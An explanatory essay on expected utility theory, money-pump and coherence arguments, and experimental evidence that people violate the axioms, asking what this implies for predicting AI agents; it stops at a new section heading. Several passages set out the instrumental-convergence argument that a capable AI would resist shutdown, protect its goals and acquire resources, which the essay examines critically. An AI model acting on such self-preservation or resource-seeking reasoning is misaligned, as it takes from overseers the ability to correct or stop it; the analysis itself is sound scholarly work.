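# What the failures of rational-agent models of people imply for agent models of AI

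## Expected utility theory and its use in predicting AI

Expected utility theory is a mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. An agent that fits the model assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result of an act. It multiplies each utility by the probability of that result, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944. Economists then used it for decades as their standard model of people, while experimenters found many cases in which people did not behave as it predicted. Since about 2007, some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have applied the same model to future AI systems. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI would fit the model much better than people do, and predict that it would therefore resist shutdown,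 protect its goals and gather resources.

The experiments on people are relevant to those predictions in ways that depend on why people depart from the model and what it was used to predict.

### The formula and the axioms

Write *a* for an act, *s* for a possible state of the world, P(*s*) for the probability the agent gives to that state, and U(*a*, *s*) for the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in state *s*. The expected utility of the act is then

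EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over all the states.

Suppose someone with $100 can bet on a fair coin, winning $96 on heads and losing $75 on tails. The bet would leave them with $196 or $25, which averages $110.50, so it is favourable in money. But if their utility is the square root of what they own, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The bet then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 5 = 9.5, while keeping the $100 has a utility of 10, so they decline. They would accept if the chance of heads rose above 5/9. Someone else, whose utility was the number of dollars they own, would accept the fair-coin bet. Neither is making a mistake, because expected utility theory does not specify what an agent wants.

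*Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) recounts the puzzle about money that Bernoulli used utility to solve. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^*n* dollars if that takes *n* tosses. The expected prize is infinite, but nobody would pay much to play.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to get the utilities out of choices. They considered lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and worked out what an agent's preferences between lotteries must be like for some utility function to reproduce them. Four conditions, the axioms, are enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, restates them for mathematicians new to the subject; in plain words they are:

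- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* An agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B. Nothing is so good or so bad that the faintest chance of it overrides everything else.
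- *Independence.* Mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both A and B does not change the agent's preference between them.

Independence is the least obvious of these. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* illustrates it with a coin toss that decides which of two countries a traveller will visit. If spending money is added to one of the trips, the traveller should prefer the new gamble to the original, whatever the other trip is, because they would rather have the money than not.

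In their representation theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function can assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is *p*. Independence then permits replacing every outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.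 Because the 0 and 1 are arbitrary, multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change any choice. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the result to agents that have to supply their own probabilities.

The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms. It does not show that any actual agent does, or how such an agent makes its choices. A program that stores a table of utilities and calculates expected utility from it might make the same choices as one that follows rules of thumb and contains no utilities. A theory that covers both is an as-if model, meaning it is meant to predict behaviour but not to describe the process that produces it.

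In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI risk researcher Yudkowsky (2017) describes Robert, a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. Robert takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and refuses every option that costs more than $600,000. None of his options falls in between. An observer could equally well describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. Robert may find the idea of pricing a life repugnant and may never have thought of a number.

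The distinction matters for trained AI systems. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns reward more likely. The reward is an explicit number, but it is part of the training process. Levine warns that the finished system often does not pursue reward in use, especially where conditions differ from those in training.

### A money pump with prices

The usual argument for expecting an agent to satisfy the axioms is that a clever trader can take all the money of an agent that violates them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a job candidate in 1955 and a corrupt dean. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth a $500 cut in salary, but prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference in pay is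 too large to give up for rank.

The candidate holds A. The dean offers C in exchange for A and a $20 bribe, and the candidate pays. The dean then offers B for C and another $20, and then A for B and $20 more. The candidate now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and still prefers C to A, so the dean can start again. A series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss is called a money pump.

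A candidate who knows the three offers in advance can do better by reasoning backwards. At the last offer, the candidate would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the middle offer would therefore lead to having A and being $60 poorer, and the candidate prefers C to that. So the candidate pays once to get C and then stops trading, which ends the money pump.

Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to leave the candidate with A and make no more offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if the candidate refuses that too, to swap A for C at no charge. The candidate again reasons backwards. They would accept C at the end, so the middle choice is between B and C, and they would take B. The opening choice is therefore between B and A minus $20. As long as the candidate prefers A to B by more than $20,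 they will pay, despite their foresight, for something they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

### The coherence argument

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that systems able to improve themselves will converge on the design found in von Neumann's economics. He explained the mechanism in a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and use up its time and energy. Competitors gain by finding such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection gradually remove them, but only the ones that some competitor is exploiting at the time. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for all of them in advance. Omohundro argued that the limit of this process is a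 rational economic agent with an explicitly written utility function.

An agent that maximizes expected utility would protect its utility function, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. It would resist shutdown even if it cared only about chess, because it couldn't win games while switched off. It would also take resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. The general thesis, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful.

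Yudkowsky's version does not depend on self-modification. It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, a course of action for which some available alternative does strictly better. Circular preferences lead to dominated strategies, and he argues that violations of independence do too. Many people violate independence by preferring a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the player must first toss a coin and gets nothing if it lands heads. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Preferring the certain million means that U($1m) is greater than 0.9 × U($5m). Preferring the 45% gamble means that 0.45 × U($5m) is greater than 0.5 × U($1m). Doubling both sides shows that 0.9 × U($5m) is greater than U($1m), which contradicts the first inequality, so no utilities fit both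 preferences.

Yudkowsky imagines extracting money from this pattern with a switch that selects the prize and starts at the million. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. The coin lands tails, so the game goes ahead, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back to the certain million. Leaving the switch alone would have brought the same prize for two cents less. Yudkowsky concludes that if people never catch a powerful AI wasting things it wants in ways like this, it will look to them at least approximately like an expected utility maximiser. He concedes that his demonstrations are not proofs.

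The coherence argument is that capable agents will avoid sure losses and will therefore act as if maximising expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales divides it into three premises that are easier to test: a money pump exists for violations of each of the four axioms (*exploitability*), advanced AI will not be open to money pumps (*avoidance*), and knowing that an AI acts as if maximising expected utility helps predict what it will do (*informativeness*). Bales rejects all three. Exploitability and informativeness can be checked on paper, but mathematics alone can't settle avoidance because it is a claim about what training and competition do to real systems.

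### Exploitability

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Gustafsson, who sets out to defend all four axioms, finds only something close to one. An AI might prefer A to B and B to C, but find C so terrible that it will accept no chance of it. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same to remove a 1% risk or a one-in-a-trillion risk. The AI gets a lower risk of C for each penny, so it has no sure loss, even though the payments look extravagant.

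*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes deliberately giving an AI ranked priorities, in which no quantity of a lower good makes up for any loss of a higher one, so that it accepts shutdown. Such priorities violate continuity, but this weakens the coherence argument only somewhat. The agent still has goals, and unless its designers choose the ranking carefully, it can still seek resources to pursue them.

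The completeness assumption matters more. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has objected that there are no coherence theorems, in the sense of theorems proving that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern dominated strategies. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument behind his illustrations, does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

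An agent can lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent, in which case adding a dollar to either one makes the agent prefer it. It can also have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which case adding a dollar may not create a preference. In his example, someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album will probably still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar bill. An agent with preferential gaps violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

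A trader could try to pump the agent for money by offering it the album for its egg, and then offering the egg back for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up a dollar short, but nothing forces it to. Thornley suggests that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it will then refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that if an agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them, this policy blocks every money pump against completeness and never requires the agent to act against a preference.

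Gustafsson's book came out before Thornley's objection but already contains a reply to policies of this kind. Once the egg is gone it is a sunk cost, and only the options still open should guide a choice. On that principle Gustafsson constructs a pump that does force the agent's hand. The agent holds the egg and faces up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
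2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album minus $1.

We can work backwards from offer 4, where the agent might accept or refuse. At offer 3, refusing risks ending up with the album minus $1 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the album, so a cautious agent takes the album. At offer 2, the agent is in effect choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and again it might go either way. At offer 1, refusing risks ending up with the egg minus $2 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg minus $1, so the cautious agent pays the dollar, even though refusing all four offers would have cost it nothing.

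An agent with Thornley's policy avoids even this, because it would not pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or take the album minus a dollar after refusing the album. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational agent may let refused offers influence its later choices. Gustafsson holds that it may not. Someone predicting machines needs to know instead whether a system might let them, and a system that keeps a record of its past choices easily could.

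Bales is also unconvinced by Thornley, at least when the aim is to model an agent's behaviour and not the decision process behind it. In that case, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds. His view has some merit, because an agent that has swapped the egg for the album, and now refuses the egg minus a dollar, looks from outside just like an agent that prefers the album. An observer could tell them apart only by starting the agent afresh many times and seeing it sometimes keep the egg and sometimes swap it.

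Thornley's objection also leaves part of the argument intact. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and for the form of independence that the theorem needs rely on completeness, but his pumps against circular preferences and for a weak form of independence do not.

Independence was still in dispute in 2026. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that agents who shy away from bets with unknown odds, a common human pattern that violates independence, will pay for what they could have had for nothing. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, argues instead that an agent can drop independence and remain safe from exploitation. The answer depends largely on whether to judge an agent at each step by what still lies ahead or by its whole plan, the point on which Thornley and Gustafsson disagree. The player at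 Yudkowsky's switch could decide before the toss to go for the $5 million and keep to that decision, in which case they would pay one penny for a gamble they wanted.

Exploitability is unsupported as Bales states it, but a narrower claim holds. Circular preferences expose an agent to sure losses, and so do the violations of independence in Yudkowsky's example, if the agent decides afresh at every step.

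### Informativeness

Even if someone fixed these problems and showed that every advanced AI will act as if maximising expected utility, that alone would not let us predict anything about what the AI does.

The candidate who paid $60 for a contract already in hand maximised utility if the history in which exactly those payments take place has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. A more plausible utility function lets the value of each contract depend on the time, so that C is best at noon, B at five past and A at ten past. A utility function can also be made to fit a robot that twitches at random or one that never moves. The beliefs attributed to an agent can be adjusted just as freely. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may expect a dry day or may not mind the rain. Levine notes that without further assumptions nobody can infer both an agent's goals and its beliefs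 about the world from behaviour alone.

Gustafsson has to block this move as well, or no sequence of choices would count as irrational. He treats two outcomes as different only where a rational agent could care about the difference. This is little help with an unfamiliar machine, because the observer does not know which differences the machine cares about, though it may be enough for a theory of rationality. Another repair assigns utilities only to the state of the world at a given moment, not to how it got there. The candidate's round trip then counts as a plain loss again, but the model can no longer represent ordinary aims such as keeping a promise.

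The predictions have to come from assumptions about goals. One chess machine might assign a utility of 1 to each game it wins, at any time and place and without limit. Another might assign 1 to histories in which it plays a legal move when asked and otherwise does nothing, and 0 to all others. Both satisfy all four axioms, but only the first has a reason to stay switched on and acquire more hardware. Bales concludes that the model becomes informative once there are grounds for restricting the utility functions an AI might have, and that those grounds must come from outside the model, such as from knowledge of how developers train these systems.

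### What human failures can show

Experimenters found that people's choices did not fit any utility function of the kind economists were prepared to use. Such a function covers outcomes specified in advance, such as sums of money or years of life, stays the same from one question to the next, and does not depend on how the choice is worded. If these restrictions are dropped so that some utility function fits any behaviour, no experiment could show that people are not expected utility maximisers. For example, a framing effect is a change in choice caused by a change in description that leaves the outcomes the same. A theorist could account for it by making utility depend on the wording, but the model would then fit every answer already given without predicting how people would respond to a new wording.

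So "the model fails" has to mean that, with the outcomes fixed beforehand, no single utility function combined with reasonable probabilities fits the choices well enough to predict further ones. The accuracy required depends on the use. A model that wrongly predicts half of people's choices between nearly equal gambles can still correctly predict that they will pick up a free $100. The arguments about AI risk mostly need coarse predictions about whether an AI will resist shutdown, acquire resources and protect its goals. A departure from the axioms weakens those arguments only if it changes these coarse predictions.

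People are the most capable general agents that anyone knows well, and experiments reproducibly show them violating the axioms. Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from this. Omohundro expects self-improving machines to remove their own irrationality, and cites the $8 billion that people were spending on self-improvement each year as a sign of how strong the urge is. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that many people do not want to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense, and that they should count as evidence against his model. Naudé suggests that AI systems may resemble *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, more closely than people do. But he adds that machines also have finite computing power, and maximising expected utility exactly over every possible future would take far more than any machine has.

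These writers are partly discussing different things, because human irrationality takes several forms. Being unable to work through a million options is a different problem from answering the same question differently before and after lunch. An AI system might have either problem without the other. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models directly on the four axioms, but a result for one model is a poor guide to its successors unless we also know what produced it. For each human failure, then, three questions need an answer.

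1. What causes it in people, and does an AI system have that cause?
2. If not, can training on human data copy the result? Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict large amounts of mostly human text, and a model might pick up a habit from that text without the circumstances that produced the habit in people.
3. Does any pressure remove it? Later training might, or commercial competition, or the system's own efforts to improve itself.

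A failure carries over to AI if the system shares the cause or training copies the effect, and if no later pressure removes it.

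## Where the model fails for people and where it holds

Some of the experiments contradict one of the four axioms, and others contradict assumptions that economists added to make the axioms testable, for example that people care about their total wealth or that their preferences stay the same from one week to the next. The best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais presented in 1953, contradicts the independence axiom.

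### The Allais paradox

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, put a version of Allais's problem to 72 students and academics. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. The first choice was between

- A: a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing
- B: 2,400 for certain

and the second was between

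- C: a 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing
- D: a 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing.

In the first choice 82% took B, and in the second 83% took C. Looking at individuals, 61% chose both B and C.

No utility function fits that pair of choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Choosing B over A means that

U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.66 × U(2,400).

Subtracting 0.66 × U(2,400) from both sides leaves

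0.34 × U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500).

But choosing C over D means that 0.33 × U(2,500) > 0.34 × U(2,400), which is the opposite. The subtraction also shows why the pattern violates independence. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, and removing something common to both should not change which one people prefer. Their preference does change, apparently because a 1% chance of getting nothing matters more to them when the alternative is certain.

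Most respondents (80%) also preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most (65%) preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. These preferences have the same structure as the ones Yudkowsky exploited with a switch.

The effect also appears when professionals choose between bets on real events, without stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Most took the certain $25,000. In the second problem, both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points, and the other payoffs stayed the same. Most now chose the option that could pay $75,000. 53% of the managers made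 both of these choices, which together violate independence.

One defence of the model is that ending up with nothing feels worse after turning down a certain prize, so the "nothing" in A is a different outcome from the "nothing" in C. People may well feel this way, but this defence requires giving up the version of the model that treats outcomes as sums of money. Another defence is that the Allais choices are mistakes. Leonard Savage made them himself when he first saw the problem, and on reflection decided that he had been wrong.

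### Bets with unknown odds

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a problem for Savage's theorem, in which the agent supplies the probabilities. He imagined two urns of red and green balls, one with equal numbers of each and the other with unknown proportions. People generally prefer to bet on the first.

Suppose the prize is $100 for drawing a named colour. Someone who would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second must think that red has a probability below one half in the second. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on green, they must think the same of green. But every ball in the second urn is red or green, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are below one half. The shape of the utility function can't explain these preferences, because every bet has the same two outcomes, $100 and nothing.

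Tversky and Kahneman cite later evidence that people often prefer betting on a subject they know well, even though the odds are vague, to betting on a chance event that has clear odds and that they consider equally likely. A general dislike of vague odds therefore does not quite describe people's behavior.

### Gains, losses and wording

Kahneman and Tversky also changed the gains in several of their problems to losses. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose the first option of each pair.

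| Options | As gains | As losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 8% |
| A 90% chance of 3,000, or a 45% chance of 6,000 | 86% | 8% |
| A 0.2% chance of 3,000, or a 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 27% | 70% |

In the first row, 92% of respondents preferred a gamble with an average loss of 3,200 to a certain loss of 3,000. A dislike of uncertainty cannot explain this, since the option they rejected was certain and had the smaller average loss.

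This reversal, the reflection effect, does not violate any of the four axioms on its own. A utility function for wealth could bend one way above a person's present wealth and the other way below it, but the bend would have to move every time the person got richer or poorer. To show that it does move, Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine that they had received 1,000 and then had to choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% chose the certain 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% of them gambled. Both groups were choosing between being 1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of being 1,000 or 2,000 richer.

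A textbook on artificial intelligence gives an example in its section on *Prospect Theory*. Anthony has $1 million and Betty has $4 million. Each chooses between ending up with $2 million for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1 million or $4 million. If they have the same utility function for wealth, they should make the same choice. But the certain $2 million would double Anthony's wealth and halve Betty's, so he may well take it while she gambles.

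Wording alone can produce the same reversal. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group 78% chose the second, although the programmes were the same. This framing effect violates an assumption too basic to be listed among the four axioms, that an agent has preferences about lotteries and not about descriptions of them.

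### Choosing, pricing and waiting

The way a question asks for an answer can matter as well. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. A typical pair, which the economists David Grether and Charles Plott used in 1979, is

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

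When people are offered two bets that are each worth about $3.85 on average, many choose the safer one but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The effect persisted when Grether and Plott used real money, although they had suspected it would disappear under proper economic conditions.

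If someone chooses a safer bet over a riskier one but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5, their preferences appear to be circular. They prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, value the riskier one as much as $5, prefer $5 to $3.50, and value $3.50 as much as the safer bet. That would violate transitivity, but the prices may not reflect how much they value the bets. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by adding direct choices between each bet and a sum of money. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular choices, and about two thirds came from people pricing the riskier bet too high. So the reversals occur mostly because choosing and pricing give different measures of the same preferences. Utilities inferred from a system's answers may likewise depend on how the questions are asked.

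Choices about time require an assumption beyond the four axioms. Economists usually assume that people discount the future exponentially, so that each week of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Under this assumption, a person choosing between $100 and $110 a week later makes the same choice whether the $100 is available today or in ten weeks.

Most people's choice between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one depends on how far off both payments are. A common description of this behaviour is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *A* after a delay *D* has the value *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 0.25 per week and a person can have $100 now or $110 next week. The $110 is worth 110 / 1.25 = $88 today, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are ten weeks further off, the $100 is worth 100 / 3.5 = $28.60 and the $110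 is worth 110 / 3.75 = $29.30, so the person plans to wait for the $110. After ten weeks they will change their mind and take the $100, even though they have learned nothing new.

In a 1995 experiment with real rewards by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein, 34 of 36 participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both drew nearer. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) found very little of this effect in choices about when to receive money, and clearly more in choices about when to do tedious work.

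### Rabin's calibration result

Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either lose them $100 or win them $110. The traditional explanation is that the utility of money is curved, as in the square-root example. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation has absurd consequences.

Suppose someone maximises the expected utility of their wealth, would turn down the bet however rich they were, and never values an extra dollar more when they are richer. Their possible wealth can be divided into blocks of $110. When their wealth is at the top of a block, they turn down the bet, so the next $110 is worth no more to them than the last $100. That last $100 is worth at most 10/11 of its block, because the block's first $10 is worth at least as much per dollar. So each block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one below it.

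Suppose the block just below the person's present wealth is worth 1. The blocks above it are worth at most 10/11, then 100/121, and so on, so their total never exceeds 10, however many we add. The blocks below are worth at least 1, then 1.1, then 1.21, and the first eight add up to more than 11.4. Eight blocks are $880, so losing $880 would lower this person's utility by more than any amount of money could raise it. They would have to turn down an even chance of losing $880 or winning a billion dollars. Rabin's own example is a loss of $1,000 against a gain of any size.

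A similar result holds even if the person refuses the bet only below some level of wealth. In an example from *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, Neville turns down an even chance of losing $50 or gaining $55, but only as long as he has less than about $20,000. It follows that with $15,000 he would refuse an even chance of losing $1,500 or gaining $150,000.

An ordinary utility curve implies almost no risk aversion over small bets. Someone with $20,000 whose utility is the square root of their wealth would risk losing $100 on a coin toss for a possible gain of $100.25. Any curve that made them demand more than $110 would have to bend so sharply that large gains would be nearly worthless to them.

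Readers of the post about Neville suggested other reasons he might refuse the bet, such as suspecting that the coin is rigged or thinking that a possible $55 isn't worth the trouble. These are sensible reasons to turn down a bet from a stranger, but they don't depend on the curvature of his utility function, so they don't undermine Rabin's point.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports a more technical reply by the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who hold that the result counts against expected utility of wealth but not of income. They are right that the axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of wealth. However, someone who values each gain or loss separately will treat two routes to the same final wealth differently, as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did. Giving up the independence axiom doesn't easily avoid the problem either, since Safra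 and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general theories that drop expected utility.

Curvature also wrongly predicts people's choices about insurance. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine a policy that they found barely worth its price, then offered an alternative at half the premium. If they suffered a loss, they would have a 50% chance of paying the other half and being fully covered, and a 50% chance of getting their money back and bearing the loss. Only 20% wanted the alternative.

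Let *p* be the probability of a loss, and set the utility of an uninsured loss at 0 and the utility of no loss and no premium at 1. Because full insurance is only just worth buying, having paid the full premium has a utility of 1 − *p*. If utility is curved in the usual way, having paid half the premium has a utility of at least 1 − *p*/2. The cheaper policy then has an expected utility of at least

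(1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*/2) + (*p*/2) × (1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*,

which is at least as good as full insurance. Someone who buys insurance because of the curvature of utility should therefore be happy with the cheaper policy, but 80% of the students refused it.

### Prospect theory

Rabin suspected that people turn down small bets because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. This is a central idea of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose rather than how they should choose. Unlike expected utility theory, it says that people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and multiply those values by weights that differ from the probabilities.

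Tversky and Kahneman gave the theory its standard form in 1992. They estimated its numbers from 25 graduate students, who each spent three hour-long sessions choosing between gambles and certain sums. For the median student, the value of a gain or loss *x* was

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes people less sensitive to further changes as they get further from the reference point. This favours caution about gains and risk-taking about losses. The 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion, and means that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The weighting function is

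*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, so a change from 99% to 100% has much more effect than one from 50% to 51%. With several possible gains, the weight of each one is *w* of the chance of doing at least that well, minus *w* of the chance of doing better.

These numbers reproduce the Allais choices. The function gives *w*(0.33) = 0.334, *w*(0.34) = 0.339 and *w*(0.99) = 0.912. Let the value of 2,400 be 1, which makes the value of 2,500 equal to 1.037. Option A offers a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 99% chance of at least 2,400, so its value is

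0.334 × 1.037 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 1 = 0.924.

Option B is worth 1, so the theory predicts B. In the second problem, C is worth 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346 and D is worth 0.339, so the theory predicts C. The 1% chance of nothing reduces the weight in the first problem by almost 9%, while the extra 1% chance of winning in the second adds only half a percentage point.

The theory also avoids Rabin's absurdity. With the same numbers, a person needs a possible gain of about $274 to risk $100 on a coin toss, and about $2,740 to risk $1,000. They are very cautious, but equally so at both scales, and they would certainly toss a coin for $1,000 against a billion. (The median student asked for only $202 to risk $100, so the fitted functions exaggerate the caution.)

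A further prediction is that people's attitude to risk depends on both whether they face gains or losses and how probable those are. For probable gains, 88% of the students' choices were cautious, and for probable losses 87% were risk-seeking. The pattern reversed for improbable outcomes, where 78% of choices were risk-seeking for gains and 80% were cautious for losses. A 1% chance of $200 was worth $10 to the median student, five times its average payout, while a 50% chance of $200 was worth only $76, less than its average payout of $100. This pattern helps explain how the same person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

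Prospect theory describes what people do once they have framed a choice around a reference point, but Tversky and Kahneman say that no formal theory predicts which reference point they will use. An economist who can pick the reference point after seeing the choice has some of the same freedom to make the model fit as one who can pick the utility function.

### How well the findings have survived

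The findings from the 1979 paper have held up much better than many famous findings in psychology, which failed when other researchers repeated the experiments with larger samples. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the paper's problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little besides the currency and the amounts. When they pooled the countries, 94% of the individual results replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between pairs of problems. But 77% of the results measured separately in each country were weaker than the originals.

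The reflection effect was the least reliable. In one comparison that tests for it, the effect appeared in only 16% of the countries, mainly because people had no clear preference in either version of the problem. The other five effects, including the certainty and framing effects, appeared in every country.

Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices and expected utility theory for about 44%. This comparison favours prospect theory because they counted every pair that fits expected utility as also fitting some version of prospect theory. Comparing the results with guessing is more useful. In a pair like Allais's, two of the four possible combinations fit expected utility, one fits only prospect theory, and one fits neither. If people chose by tossing coins, 50% of pairs would fit expected utility, 25% would fit only prospect theory,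 and 25% would fit neither. The actual averages were about 44%, 47% and 9%. People do change their answers when asked the same question twice, but that kind of inconsistency would not produce one combination so much more often than the reverse one.

Individuals also differ a good deal from the averages. In this sample, the most common number of departures from expected utility in the direction of prospect theory was five out of a possible 13. An earlier replication by Philip Millroth and colleagues, whose participants were mostly poor with numbers, found that the most common number was two out of nine, and that nobody showed all nine. The typical person in textbooks, who makes every one of these mistakes, therefore combines the behavior of different people.

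There is more disagreement about loss aversion. A coefficient of 1 would mean no loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102, a little below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), a post on the blog Healthcare Economist, describes two smaller reviews with lower results. One covered 17 studies of gambles and found 1.31, and the other covered 33 studies of brand choice and found between 1.49 and 1.73.

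Estimates of loss aversion may depend more on who takes part than on which statistics are used. Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) measured loss aversion with real incentives in three representative surveys of the United States, with 3,000 people in total. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles that lose money on average. In earlier work, mostly with students, 70% to 90% of participants were loss averse. Loss aversion was also more common among people with high cognitive ability, which is hard to square with the view that it is a simple error of calculation. Many people do seem to be loss averse about money, but it is much harder to defend the claim that everyone weighs losses twice as heavily as gains.

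Most of these studies use a small number of chosen problems, which may exaggerate how often the model fails. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) avoided this by collecting choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and using machine learning to find the best utility and weighting functions for each theory. Prospect theory still predicted choices better than expected utility theory, but their most accurate interpretable model was a mixture that switched between functions depending on the gambles on offer. If that is right, no single pair of functions describes how people choose, and the 1992 estimates are best read as averages.

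### Consistency on budgets

The experiments above test for particular violations. Revealed-preference tests are more general and check whether any utility function fits a person's choices.

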